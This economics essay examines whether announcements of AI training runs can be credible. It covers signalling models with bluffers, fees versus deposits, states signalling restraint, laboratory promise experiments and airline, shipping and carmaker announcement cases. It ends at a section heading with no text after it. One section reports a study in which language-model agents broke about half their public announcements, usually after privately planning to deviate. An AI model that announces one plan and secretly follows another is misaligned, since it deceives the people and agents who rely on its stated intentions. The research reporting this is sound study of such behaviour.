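Economists usually illustrate the point with two hunters who can catch a stag only together, but Farrell and Rabin's payoffs would also suit two developers considering a pause. If both pause, each gets 9. If both train, each gets 7. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and the other gets 8. A developer that expects its rival to pause would rather pause too, because it then gets 9 instead of 8, so a promise to pause is self-committing. But a developer that secretly means to train also wants its rival to pause, because it then gets 8 instead of 7.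 The rival should pause only if it is more than 87.5 per cent sure that the promise is sincere, and under Aumann's argument the promise does not help it decide.

Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but suspect that talk would still help considerably. In a laboratory game in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000), with the message sent before the decision, most pairs reached the better outcome. Charness also quotes Farrell's remark that the order matters. Aumann's criticism is compelling if a player has already decided what to do when it chooses its message. The case is less clear if the player chooses its message first, since a player that expects to be believed then has good reason to keep its word. *Believing When Credible* (Schlag and Vida, 2020) likewise finds that credibility is sensitive to timing. This distinction is hard for an outsider to apply, because a company does not reveal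 when it made up its mind.

Alder's notice that it will start a run barely passes the test. If Alder planned to wait, it would earn 0 whatever Birch did, so it would gain nothing by misleading Birch.

Now let some of the companies that announce runs be bluffers. A bluffer has no chips and cannot start, but gains 2 if its rival waits, perhaps because it keeps customers who would have moved to the rival's new model. It wants Birch to believe a notice that it will never carry out. Let s be the share of announcers who are serious. If Birch starts anyway, it loses 2 against a serious announcer and earns 6 against a bluffer:

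Birch's expected profit from starting = −2s + 6(1 − s) = 6 − 8s.

This is positive when s, the share of serious announcers, is below 0.75, and Birch then ignores the notice and starts. If 60 per cent are serious, starting is worth 1.2 to Birch. A serious Alder that foresees this does best to wait, and earns 0 instead of 6. If 80 per cent are serious, starting would lose Birch 0.4, so it waits, and every bluffer collects 2. Other companies may then notice that bluffing is rewarded, and the share of serious announcers will gradually fall towards 75 per cent, below which notices are ignored.

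A regulator can tolerate many more bluffers than a rival can. Suppose that booking testers costs the regulator 1 and that having them ready for a genuine run is worth 4. If s is the share of notices that are serious, the regulator should book testers whenever 4s is greater than 1, that is, whenever more than a quarter of notices are serious. A notice system that rivals have learned to ignore could therefore still be worth running for the regulator.

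Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, gave Aumann's argument a more formal basis. In their example, two firms decide whether to invest in new software, which brings in 100 for each firm only if both invest. Investing costs the second firm 90. It costs the first firm 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 otherwise, and only the first firm knows which. Without communication, the second firm expects to lose at least 10 by investing, so neither firm invests. If a firm loses 1 whenever the other invests, the first firm can announce its cost truthfully, and both invest when that cost is low. If a firm instead gains 1 whenever the other invests, a first firm with high costs will claim to have low ones. Even though this gain is small compared with the profit of 10 from investing together, it makes the announcement useless, and neither firm invests in any equilibrium.

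They also proved a general result for cases where only the sender has private information. If the receiver has two options, and every type of sender strictly prefers that it choose the same one, whatever the sender plans to do itself, then free talk changes nothing. The game with bluffers nearly meets this condition, but a serious Alder that waits is indifferent to what Birch does, so the proof does not strictly apply. If the receiver has more than two options (Birch might, for example, respond to a doubtful notice with a smaller run), some information can get through even between parties with poorly aligned interests, although Baliga and Morris call such communication very fragile.

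### Charging for the notice

A regulator could charge every announcer a fee. A bluffer gains 2 by announcing, so a fee above 2 deters all bluffers, provided they cannot get it back. Birch then knows that anyone who announces is serious, and it waits.

Even a charge that is too small to do this can help. If 60 per cent of companies are serious and the charge is 1, there is an equilibrium in which half of the bluffers announce and Birch waits half the time. The bluffers break even, and serious developers make a profit of 1 after paying the nonrefundable charge. Without the charge, they would earn nothing.

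In the example so far, every serious developer finishes its run. Now suppose a serious developer has a 10 per cent chance of discovering a danger, stopping, and earning 0. Its expected profit when Birch waits falls from 6 to 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. Two kinds of charge now have different effects.

Under a nonrefundable fee of F, a bluffer nets 2 − F and a serious developer nets 5.4 − F on average. A fee between 2 and 5.4 therefore deters bluffers but leaves serious developers willing to file. Under a refundable deposit of D, a bluffer always loses the deposit and nets 2 − D. A serious developer loses the deposit only when it stops, so it nets 5.4 − 0.1D on average. Any deposit between 2 and 54 would therefore deter bluffers and still leave serious developers an average profit.

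The deposit looks much less attractive once the developer has to decide whether to stop. Suppose Alder has paid 3 and its testers find a flaw. If it finishes and releases the model anyway, it expects to lose 1 through repairs and lawsuits, while outsiders would bear most of the harm.

| Outcome | Fee of 3 | Deposit of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffer, if Birch waits | −1 | −1 |
| Serious developer, finishes the run | 3 | 6 |
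| Serious developer, average | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| Serious developer, finds the flaw and stops | −3 | −3 |
| Serious developer, finds the flaw and goes ahead | −4 | −1 |

Under the fee, Alder loses 3 by stopping and 4 by going ahead, so it stops. It would have stopped without the fee too, since the fee is lost either way. Under the deposit, Alder loses 3 by stopping and only 1 by going ahead, so it releases a model that it would have withdrawn if there were no deposit. Even the smallest useful deposit, just above 2, would lead the company to release a model with any flaw that would cost it less than 2.

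A fee gives nobody a financial reason to continue a dangerous run, but it leaves serious developers worse off than a deposit would. At a charge of 2.1, a serious developer's average payoff is 3.3 under a fee and 5.19 under a deposit, a difference of 1.89 that falls on the honest majority. The regulator could spend the fees on testing, but developers would still have some reason to object.

Safety stops also make Birch a little harder to deter, because Alder may abandon its run and leave the market open. If Birch would earn 6 in that case, its expected profit from starting is 6 − 7.2s, and it waits only when more than 83 per cent of announcers are serious. Once a charge deters the bluffers, s is 1, and Birch still does better by waiting.

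### Which assumptions carry the result

The fee works because a serious developer gains more than a bluffer from making its rival wait. Call the bluffer's gain g, the profit of a lone starter V, and the chance of a safety stop q. The two ranges are then

- fee: g < F < (1 − q)V
- deposit: g < D < (1 − q)V/q

If g were 10 instead of 2, a fee would have to exceed 10, and no serious developer expecting to gain 5.4 would pay it. A deposit of 11 would still separate serious developers from bluffers, and would leave the serious developer an average profit of 4.3. A deposit therefore detects bluffers better than a fee, because mostly bluffers forfeit it, but a larger deposit also discourages more safety stops.

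The bluffer in the example cannot start a run at all, but a real one might rent a few chips for a week, call that a training run, and ask for its deposit back. Someone would have to check that the run was as large as announced. A fee needs no such check, because it doesn't depend on anything that happens after filing.

In the example the companies also meet only once. If they met every year, Birch could remember who had bluffed, and Alder might keep its word so that its next notice would be believed. This would help established companies more than new ones. The developers in the example also know each other's profits, whereas a real regulator would have to guess how much a bluff is worth and would probably guess badly. If the guess is too low, developers will bluff again, and if it is too high, honest developers will either stay silent or not train.

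Finally, the game counts only the developers' own payoffs, so a charge can make a notice believable even when the announced run is not good for the public. The rule succeeds in the game if Birch waits and Alder trains, but the public might be better off if both waited, or if both trained and their models were safe and useful.

### Four ways to pay for credibility

The theory behind the fee began with Michael Spence's 1973 model of education. Suppose a good job pays 10 more than a poor one, and that the effort of a difficult course is equivalent to losing 6 for an able student and 12 for a less able one. Only the able student takes the course, so employers can rely on the certificate even if the course teaches nothing useful. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, because the two kinds of student behave differently and employers can tell them apart. *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007),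 a survey of the field, treats this outcome first. Spence's students separate because the course is harder for some than for others, whereas Alder and the bluffers face the same fee and separate because they gain different amounts.

In international relations, James Fearon distinguished in 1997 between tying hands and sinking costs. A government ties its hands when it makes a statement that it would suffer for breaking, such as a public promise to defend an ally. It sinks costs when it pays upfront, whatever it does later. Mobilising troops does some of each, since the money is gone and the army is better placed to fight. Kai Quek added two more kinds of costly signal in 2021. Installment costs fall due later, whatever the government does, like the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are paid upfront, but the government can partly recover them by acting as it said it would. Quek's example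 is a government that builds bomb shelters, which cost money now but reduce its losses if it goes to war.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner brought these ideas into AI policy in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Private companies lead much of AI development, and their incentives, as the report notes, may differ from those of their home governments, so a costly signal from one may reveal little about the other. A notice of a training run can be any of the same four kinds of costly signal, and each case here has a total cost of 3.

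| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example for a training notice | Extra loss if the developer stops instead of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | A public promise, with a loss of reputation worth 3 | 3 |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does | A nonrefundable fee of 3 | 0 |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Three yearly payments of 1, due even after withdrawal | 0 |
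| Reducible cost | At once, with a chance to recover it | A deposit of 3 | 3 |

A public promise and a deposit both give a company more to lose if it stops. A company that publicly promises to release a model in October risks its reputation if it doesn't, even if no law requires a deposit. The yearly payments must continue after a withdrawal. Otherwise a company could file a plan it doesn't intend to carry out, benefit from its rival's hesitation for a few months, and withdraw after one payment.

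### States that want to show restraint

A state that promises not to misuse powerful AI has a harder task than a company that announces a run. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries in advance that it would not exploit AI powerful enough to threaten their survival, if it one day developed such AI. Those countries might otherwise attack first out of fear.

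In their model, state A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a signal, and state B then decides whether to fight a war that costs each side c. If B does not fight, A gains the advantage, and an aggressive A can earn V by exploiting it. Suppose c is 5, V is 20, and the signal is a sunk cost. A restrained A will pay up to 5 to avoid the war. An aggressive A will pay up to 25, since it avoids the war and then earns 20. B learns nothing from the payment, because an aggressive A will match any sum a restrained A would pay. Patell and Guest reach the same conclusion for installment costs.

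This is the reverse of the game between Alder and Birch, where the insincere sender had less to gain. Anyone proposing a fee should therefore first ask which game their case resembles. A company that announces a run to frighten off a rival probably resembles a bluffer. A company that promises a pause while secretly training may resemble the aggressive state, since it could gain an enormous lead.

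Costs that depend on later conduct work better in Patell and Guest's model. If state A loses 20 or more by exploiting its advantage, it has no reason to do so even if it is aggressive, and state B doesn't need to know whether it is. One way to impose this loss is an escrow, in which an outside party holds assets that A forfeits if it breaks its promise. Similarly, a deposit is useful for a promise to pause because the developer would lose money by ending the pause early.

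Patell and Guest see several problems with an escrow. If A gets its assets back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and break its promise the next day. A sum small enough for politicians to accept may be too small to matter to a country that powerful AI has made much richer. And a state with overwhelming power might simply seize the assets. They suggest housing many AI chips in another jurisdiction, where the United States could use them remotely for as long as it kept its promise.

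A state's intentions may also change after it has sent the signal. In the model, B should refrain from fighting only if the chance that a restrained A later turns aggressive is at most c divided by B's loss from being exploited. If that loss is 50, the chance must be no more than 10 per cent, and elections every four years could easily push it higher. A milder version of the problem arises when a company changes its chief executive between filing a notice and starting the run.

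Patell and Guest think credible restraint is difficult if rivals are certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. They are more hopeful if rivals are unsure, as rivals probably would be, because each measure then only has to reduce the fear of attack somewhat. They would combine measures such as regular diplomacy, rules on the military's use of AI, and a larger role for Congress in decisions to strike first. Each measure is a weak signal on its own, and whether the measures add up is an open question that the paper's formal models do not address.

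### Weak audiences and rich companies

A public promise binds the sender only if somebody punishes the sender for breaking it. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain by it. Other governments could respond only if they still had some leverage. But Patell and Guest also cite one survey experiment which concluded that audience costs can make such assurances credible, so the effect is unlikely to be zero.

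Companies answer to customers, investors and journalists, who can seldom tell whether a cancelled plan was a bluff or was stopped for safety reasons. If they punish every cancellation, the loss of reputation has the same effect as a deposit.

A notice also reaches several audiences. Farrell and Gibbons, in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, show that the presence of one audience may either discipline a speaker's relationship with another or undermine it. A developer that exaggerates to its rivals risks being questioned by a regulator, which should make it more careful. But investors may reward the same exaggeration. If they give 3 to any company whose notice they believe, a bluffer gains 5 in all, and a fee of 3 no longer deters it. The fee would have to lie between 5 and 8.4, since serious developers also receive the extra 3. CSET adds that costly signals can be noisy and occasionally confuse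 some audiences. Investors might take payment of a large fee as proof that the model will be good.

Fees may be less effective against large companies because those companies may have more to gain from bluffing. The most common complaint is that they can afford the fees, but wealth alone does not matter in the game, because a rich bluffer that pays 3 to gain 2 is still worse off. A company whose existing products earn billions, however, might gain 10, rather than 2, by persuading a rival to wait, so a fee of 3 would not deter it. A small developer whose successful run would earn only 2 expects 1.8 after allowing for safety stops, so any fee high enough to stop ordinary bluffers would keep it out. A flat fee could thus exclude honest small developers and admit the bluffers whose notices mislead the market most. Scaling the fee to the size of the announced run would help the small developer,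 but large companies could still bluff if the top rate were below what they stood to gain.

A penalty for lying would avoid some of this, because honest developers need not pay it. Economists have usually assumed either that a sender can say anything at no cost or that it can withhold information but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models the case in between, where a sender can lie but incurs a cost for doing so. A notice rule could create such a cost by requiring a developer to state facts that are already true when it files, such as how many chips it has under contract. Alder could later stop for safety and owe nothing, since its statement was true when it filed, while a bluffer would have to invent the contract. The size of the penalty needed depends on how often inspectors catch such inventions. To outweigh the bluffer's gain of 2, it would have to exceed 4 if they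 catch half of them and 20 if they catch one in ten.

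## Laboratory experiments on announcements and promises

Economists have tested Aumann's objection and other predictions about free announcements by paying people, mostly students, to play short games in which they can announce one move and then make another. Players often kept their word when selfish players would not have, but how often varied greatly with the payoffs. In 2026 computer scientists ran similar games with AI agents, which broke about half of their announcements.

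### Two players who want the same outcome

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, had pairs of players each choose between a safe move and a risky one. In one of their games, the safe move earned 800 points whatever the partner did. The risky move earned 1,000 points if the partner also chose it and nothing otherwise, so it was the better choice only for a player who was more than 80 per cent sure that the partner would choose it too. Some pairs played without communicating, while in others one or both players first sent a non-binding message naming a move.

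Charness's *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (1998), an early version of his 2000 article, reports that in the last 11 of 22 rounds both players took the risk in none of the pairs with no message, 53 per cent of pairs with one message, and 90 per cent of pairs with two. In the first 11 rounds the figure for one message was 65 per cent, so a single message seems to have become less effective with experience.

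Messages from both players worked best because each player needed reassurance. *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, an earlier paper by the same team, found that announcements by one player alone worked best when interests partly conflict. Each player in that game preferred a different outcome, but both wanted to avoid a mismatch. When both announced, they mismatched more often, though three rounds of announcements helped more than one round. Two developers that each hope to be the only one to train, like Alder and Birch, are closer to this game, so the result supports letting one of them file first.

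### A small change in the payoffs

Aumann's objection does not quite apply to the game with the safe 800 points, because a player who intends to play safe does not care what the partner does. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, compared it with a version in which the safe move earned 700 points if the partner also played safe and 900 if the partner took the risk, so a player who intended to play safe had a reason to promise to take the risk. Their 160 volunteers, recruited around the University of Manchester, played ten rounds, each with a new partner. In the sessions with messages, both players completed the sentence "I intend to choose" before they moved.

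| | Safe move always earns 800 | Safe move earns 700 or 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the partner that makes the risk worthwhile | 80% | 87.5% |
| Players who announced the risky move and then made it | 87% | 45% |
| Pairs who both announced the risky move and both made it | 137 of 148 | 32 of 130 |
| Pairs reaching the better outcome, with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
| Pairs reaching the better outcome, without messages | 2% | 5.5% |
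| Pairs whose moves did not match, with messages | 13.5% | 47% |
| Pairs whose moves did not match, without messages | 30% | 27% |

In the second game, announcements did some good, but they also led more pairs into a mismatch, in which the player who took the risk earned nothing. The same could happen to rival developers who only half believe each other's notices. Players also broke their word for different reasons in the two games. Among those who announced the risky move and then played safe, 75 per cent in the first game were responding to a partner who had announced the safe move, compared with 26 per cent in the second.

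Charness ran a similar game in Barcelona with a very different result. One player in each pair ticked a box on a slip of paper to announce a move, and then both chose their moves. Senders announced the risky move 95 per cent of the time and made it in 296 of those 315 cases, or 94 per cent. Receivers trusted them just as often. Without messages, players made the risky move only 35 per cent of the time. Sixty-six students played with messages and 84 without.

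In one of his three versions, players needed the same 87.5 per cent confidence as in the second Manchester game, and the results hardly differed between versions. Charness suggests that simultaneous messages are harder to interpret, that handwriting may be more credible than a computer message, or that the students in Barcelona expected more of one another. Any of these could be right. The gap between 45 per cent in one experiment and 94 per cent in another is a good reason not to apply either figure to companies.

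Charness then had 36 students choose their move before they wrote the message, and made sure the receivers knew this. Senders still announced the risky move 82 per cent of the time, but after such a message players took the risk only a little over half the time. That rate ranged from 7 per cent in one group of six to 100 per cent in another. A developer that notifies a regulator when it commits its chips has also already made its decision, which is one more reason to ask for evidence with the notice.

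In one experiment, 18 students played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does. In 79 per cent of cases, senders promised to cooperate, and they kept about one promise in ten. Two companies that promised each other a pause would be playing this game if each could gain by secretly training while the other stopped.

### Why people keep promises that cost them money

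Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, had 230 pairs at the University of California, Santa Barbara, play a trust game once. Player A could end the game, leaving each player with $5 ($7 in some sessions), or trust player B. B could then keep $14 and leave A nothing, or accept $10 and roll a die that gave A a five-in-six chance of $12. If A received nothing, A could not tell whether B had kept the $14 or the die had come up wrong. A regulator has much the same difficulty telling whether a developer cancelled a training run in bad faith or because of bad luck.

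When B could not send a message, 32 of 93 Bs (34 per cent) rolled. When B could write A a free-form note, 52 of 91 (57 per cent) did. Of the 48 Bs who promised to roll, 38 did so, compared with 14 of the 43 who made no promise. Part of that gap must exist because Bs who already meant to roll were more willing to promise. Notes from A to B made no significant difference, so asking for good conduct had less effect than a promise in B's own words.

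Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation is that people feel guilty about disappointing others. Let τ be the confidence that B thinks A has in B, from 0 to 1, and let γ measure B's sensitivity to guilt. B rolls if

14 − 10γτ < 10, that is, if γτ > 0.4.

Someone with a sensitivity of 0.5 therefore keeps the promise only if they think A is more than 80 per cent confident in them. This fits the data, since Bs who rolled gave higher estimates of A's confidence in all five treatments. But people may also assume that others expect them to do whatever they already intend to do. Concern about the experimenter's opinion does not seem to be the cause. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind repeat whose results were statistically indistinguishable from the original.

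Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, tested whether people keep promises because they made them or because the other person expects them to. He had 192 students in Jena chat in pairs, and most promised to roll if they became the one to decide. He then gave half of the deciders a new partner, without telling the partners, and let the deciders read the new partner's earlier chat. The deciders thought that old and new partners expected about the same from them. Those who had made a promise rolled 73 per cent of the time for their original partner, but 54 per cent of the time for a new partner who had received a promise from someone else. Deciders who had promised nothing and kept their partner rolled 52 per cent of the time.

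His subjects, then, felt bound by their own word to a particular person and hardly at all by someone else's. A new chief executive may likewise feel little bound by a predecessor's notice, and a notice to "the public" is not addressed to a particular person. Repetition did not help, as the rate of rolling fell by about two percentage points a round over eight rounds, each with a new partner.

### Sellers who announce prices

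Harrington, Hernan-Gonzalez and Kujal (2016), in *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion*, had 242 students act as sellers of identical goods in fixed groups for at least 40 rounds. The competitive price was 54 or 55, and a price of 102 would have maximized the sellers' combined profit. In some groups, each seller could announce a price before setting one, but did not have to charge the announced price.

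Between rounds 21 and 40, two sellers with identical costs charged 79.5 on average with announcements and 69.5 without. Five of the 12 pairs with announcements settled on high, identical prices, while another five stayed near the competitive level. With so few pairs, the difference in averages could be due to chance. Among three sellers, announcements made almost no difference, with average prices of 57.7 with them and 56.3 without. Sellers who could chat freely charged far more, averaging 93.4 even in groups of four.

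Harrington and colleagues explain that an announcer with one rival has to convince only that rival, but when there are two, each must also guess whether the other believed the announcement. Several companies compete to build the largest AI models, and their costs differ, so announcements alone would probably not be enough for them to coordinate a slowdown. The same article reviews earlier experiments in which prices tended to rise when communication was costly, for example because sellers paid for each message. This fits the theory that a fee makes a message more credible, though in these experiments the sellers' success meant higher prices for customers.

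### AI agents that plan, announce and act

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the students with language models. Five agents played ten rounds of one of six games. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement after reading those before it, and then chose its move. Afterwards the agents saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted one another. The table gives the percentage of announcements that agents broke when all five ran on the same model.

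| Game | What each agent decides | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | A cheap or an expensive dish, with the bill split equally | 97 | 27 | 98 |
| El Farol bar | Whether to go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half go | 49 | 37 | 99 |
| Tragedy of the commons | How many fish to take from a lake that can collapse | 74 | 54 | 10 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Whether to volunteer, when everyone loses if nobody does | 29 | 62 | 66 |
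| Public goods | How much to pay into a shared pool | 26 | 20 | 88 |
| Weakest link | How hard to work, when the lowest effort sets the reward | 15 | 0 | 25 |

On average the agents broke 49 per cent of their announcements, and in about four fifths of these cases the private plan already described the deviation. The instructions may have encouraged this, because each agent was told to maximise its own outcome and was asked separately what it would do and what it would say. Shi and colleagues caution that the written plans may not reflect what drove the choices, and that the rates should not be read as estimates for deployed systems.

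Every model was honest in some cases and dishonest in others, and breaking an announcement did not always do harm. In the diner's dilemma, Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99 each on average, close to the maximum of 3 for a group that cooperates fully. GPT agents promised the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2.

Repetition led some agents to break fewer of their announcements. Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round of the diner's dilemma and 6 per cent in the second, though the rate in later rounds ranged from 12 to 28 per cent. In the public goods game, the share of announcements that GPT agents broke fell from 97 to 5 per cent over ten rounds. In the volunteer's dilemma, however, their rate rose from 10 to 33 per cent, and Llama agents in the El Farol bar game never broke fewer than 95 per cent.

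Agents sometimes became more honest without becoming more restrained. In mixed groups of GPT and Claude agents, nearly all first promised to order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they truthfully announced that they would order the expensive dish. Their trust scores rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but they earned no more than before. Developers who file regularly might likewise learn to describe their plans accurately without making the plans any safer.

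The models also seemed to differ in whether they treated announcements as binding. In the diner's dilemma, one Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 a round, against 2.62 for the others. It tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced it, while they ordered the expensive one. Among four GPT agents it earned 0.82, against 2.37 for the others. It did worse when it announced last, after hearing the others. Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treated announcements as commitments and the other two models treated them as cheap talk. They inferred this from the agents' moves, and when two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, the Llama agents reportedly earned more. The gaps were also much smaller in most of the other games. Still, a company that lets AI agents exchange plans with a competitor's agents should state which messages are binding.

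### Stakes, organisations and time

The students earned about $10 on average in Barcelona, £8.20 in Manchester and $16 in Santa Barbara. A developer deciding whether to honour a notice may have many millions at stake, and the experiments cannot show how that would change its choice. It has more to gain from bluffing, but also more to lose if a regulator or a large customer stops believing it.

In the experiments with students, the person who made the announcement also made the move. In a company, lawyers may draft a notice, an executive may sign it and engineers may carry out the run, so perhaps nobody feels the personal obligation that Vanberg measured. Lawyers would also choose wording that is hard to violate, such as "we currently expect to begin in March", whereas most of the students could only name a move.

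Most experimenters paired strangers so that nobody could build a reputation, whereas a regulator deals with the same few companies for years. The sellers and the AI agents stayed in fixed groups, which is closer to that situation.

The students acted within minutes of making their announcements and in that time learned only what others had announced. They faced no equivalent of a late chip delivery or the discovery that a planned training run or release was dangerous. The broken announcements in these games were therefore nearly all bluffs or responses to another player, so their frequency is weak evidence of how often an honest developer would have to withdraw an announcement.

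None of these experimenters charged players for breaking an announcement, and Shi and colleagues suggest studying such penalties in future work. An experimenter could compare a fee with a deposit by charging some players when they announce and others when they withdraw. The experimenter would also tell one announcer in ten, before the move, that the plan would now harm a third player.

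## Evidence from company announcements to rivals and customers

Airlines, shipping lines, carmakers and paper companies have announced plans in front of the same rivals for years, with millions at stake, while keeping the right to drop those plans. Most of the experiments, by contrast, involved strangers. In two competition cases, officials objected to companies announcing plans publicly while remaining free to withdraw them. Economists have also compared the factories, production plans and products that companies announced with what they then did.

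### Fares with a date but no promise

In December 1992 the American government sued eight airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP) for fixing prices. The airlines owned ATP, which distributed the fares of almost every domestic airline. According to *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994), in which the Department of Justice explains the settlement, each airline sent ATP its fare changes at least once every working day, and ATP passed them on to the other airlines and to the computers that travel agents used. An airline could attach a first ticket date to a fare, when it was supposed to go on sale, or a last ticket date, when it was supposed to end, but the airline did not have to keep to either.

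To raise a $200 fare to $220, for example, an airline could file the higher fare with a first ticket date two weeks ahead and keep selling tickets at $200. It did not risk losing passengers while it waited for its rivals to respond. If they filed the same increase for the same day, the airlines raised their fares together. If a rival held out, the airline postponed the date or withdrew the $220 fare before anyone could buy it. A Continental employee wrote that an increase could be "delayed again and again" until every participating airline cooperated.

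Airlines could also threaten one another. In April 1989 American offered discounts on a few flights a day between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta extended them to all its flights on the route. American matched Delta, but with a last ticket date only a few days away. It also filed the same low fares, with the same date and footnote code, between Dallas and Atlanta, both Delta hubs. A Delta employee recognised the Atlanta fares as "obvious retaliation". Delta restricted its Chicago discounts to two flights, and American withdrew the Atlanta fares before their last ticket date. Many travellers then paid up to $138 more for a round trip between Dallas and Chicago.

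The government identified more than fifty such agreements. Its economist studied 29 of the 400 markets affected by one of them and estimated that passengers there had overpaid by at least $11 million. The airlines settled without a trial or any admission, so no court tested these claims.

Officials had two reasons to think the dates were of little use to passengers. The airlines ran programs that sorted each day's filings and revealed links between routes, while travel agents could look up only one route at a time and could not see the footnote codes. The dates were also wrong 54 per cent of the time. In 28 per cent of cases a fare was still on sale 15 or more days after its last ticket date, and in 13 per cent the airline withdrew it early.

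### Shipping rates that only went up

Between 2009 and 2015, container shipping lines announced price increases on their websites and in the press, usually three to five weeks ahead. An announcement gave the route, the date and the increase in dollars per container, but not the full price. The European Commission's *Case AT.39850 Container Shipping* (2016) lists one round in detail. Between 26 September and 25 October 2012, 14 lines announced increases on routes from East Asia to Europe, all taking effect on 1 November. Eleven of them did so within a week. Every increase was between $500 and $550, and eight were exactly $500.

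The lines held seven to twelve such rounds a year on these routes. They never announced a decrease, although prices often fell, so the increases cannot all have lasted.

The Commission feared that a line could announce a price increase to test whether its rivals would follow, then cancel or postpone it if too few did. Customers saw only the increase, so they could not compare prices, and they could not plan around an announcement with "no committal value". The lines replied that announcements were an efficient way to inform customers, especially new ones. They disputed the Commission's legal analysis, and the Commission closed the case without deciding whether they had broken the law. When a shipper argued that the lines had agreed on prices, the Commission answered that it had found no evidence of an agreement.

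### Ban the announcement or make it binding

The two authorities chose different remedies. The American settlement banned first ticket dates for ten years, so every fare an airline filed had to be on sale already. An airline could use a last ticket date if it advertised the sale to the public or was matching another airline's sale. It could not file a fare merely to send a message, such as a higher fare that no passenger would buy while the cheaper one was available. Airlines could still make general statements, such as telling reporters that rising costs would probably push up fares, as long as they gave no dates or amounts for particular routes.

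In Europe, the shipping lines agreed to stop announcing only the amount of a price increase. For three years from December 2016, a line that chose to publish a price had to include the main charges, which make up about 90 per cent of the total, and state how long the price applied. It could not publish the price more than 31 days ahead, because few customers book earlier than that and only rivals would use the information. While the price was valid, the line could charge less but not more.

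That remedy makes price announcements more reliable for customers because a line could not charge more than it had announced, but a line could still announce more than it meant to charge. A shippers' association told the Commission that published prices were already far above actual ones and that lines might still use them to coordinate. The Commission thought coordination unlikely because customers who could compare full prices would make collusion difficult, and most lines did not publish full prices.

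The same problem would arise if an AI rule treated the notified size of a training run as a maximum. A developer that planned to use 3 × 10^25 operations, or not to train at all, could file a notice for 10^26 to impress its rivals without breaking the rule. To discourage this, the rule would have to penalize developers for using less than they notified, and the penalty, like a deposit, would also fall on developers that stopped for safety.

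### Carmakers that built less than they planned

American carmakers published their production plans for decades without any complaint of this kind reaching a settlement. The trade journal Ward's Automotive Reports printed how many cars each company intended to build in each of the coming months, up to six months ahead, and then printed revisions. Doyle and Snyder (1999), in *Information Sharing and Competition in the Motor Vehicle Industry*, matched these plans with actual production from 1965 to 1995 at General Motors (GM), Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. This gave them nearly 7,000 comparisons. They measured each gap as a percentage of the average of the plan and the output:

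gap = 100 × (output − plan) ÷ ½(output + plan)

A plan for 110,000 cars followed by an output of 100,000 therefore gives a gap of −9.5 per cent.

| Days between the plan and the end of the production month | Average gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 70 or more | −8.6% | 29.0 |
| 40–69 | −8.8% | 19.5 |
| 26–39 | −4.6% | 17.2 |
| 1–25 | −1.8% | 12.5 |

Companies usually built fewer cars than they had planned, and their early plans were the least accurate. American Motors, the smallest of the four carmakers, missed its plans by 11.6 per cent on average, compared with 5.5 per cent at GM, 4.2 at Ford and 3.6 at Chrysler. Even an honest company would tend to overestimate, because strikes, bad weather and missing parts can suddenly cut production, and few surprises raise it by as much.

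Rivals still responded to the plans. When Ford's first plan for a month was 1,000 cars higher, GM raised its next plan by 196 cars on average. When GM's plan a month ahead was 1,000 cars higher, Ford built 86 more. These are regression estimates that control for each company's own plan and the season. Because rivals moved in the same direction, Doyle and Snyder conclude that it would be "futile" for a carmaker to announce a high figure in the hope that others would cut back. They think the companies treated each other's plans as evidence of demand.

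Rivals reacted to strikes in the opposite way. If a strike cut Ford's output by 100,000 cars in a month, GM built about 33,000 more. A strike shows that a competitor is in trouble but gives no information about demand.

Caruana and Einav's *Production Targets* uses the same data and offers another explanation. The plans of GM, Ford and Chrysler exceeded eventual output by about 5 per cent six months ahead and about 10 per cent two to three months ahead, and then came down. A carmaker that raises its plan hires workers and orders parts, and reversing these steps costs money, so the plan partly commits it. In the model, each company therefore raises its plan early to avoid being pushed into a small share of the market, and cuts it back as production approaches. In a two-company example, each would produce 0.333 units if both chose their output once. With a planning stage, each plans 0.357 and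 produces 0.339, so customers get slightly more cars and the companies earn less.

A third reading is that the announcements may help companies collude. *Tacit Collusion and Voluntary Disclosure*, by Bertomeu, Evans and colleagues, models companies that restrain competition without an explicit agreement. The model predicts that such companies share more information when demand is low and when they are planning further ahead, and the researchers found 31 years of the carmakers' forecasts generally consistent with this. Doyle and Snyder could not rule out collusion either, but they thought it unlikely that GM was simply leading the others, since GM responded to Ford as much as Ford did to GM.

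Even with three decades of monthly figures, economists have been unable to settle whether the carmakers were informing, outmanoeuvring or accommodating one another. The largest AI developers start only a few very large runs a year, so a regulator watching their public notices for signs of collusion would have far less data.

### Abandoned mills and late software

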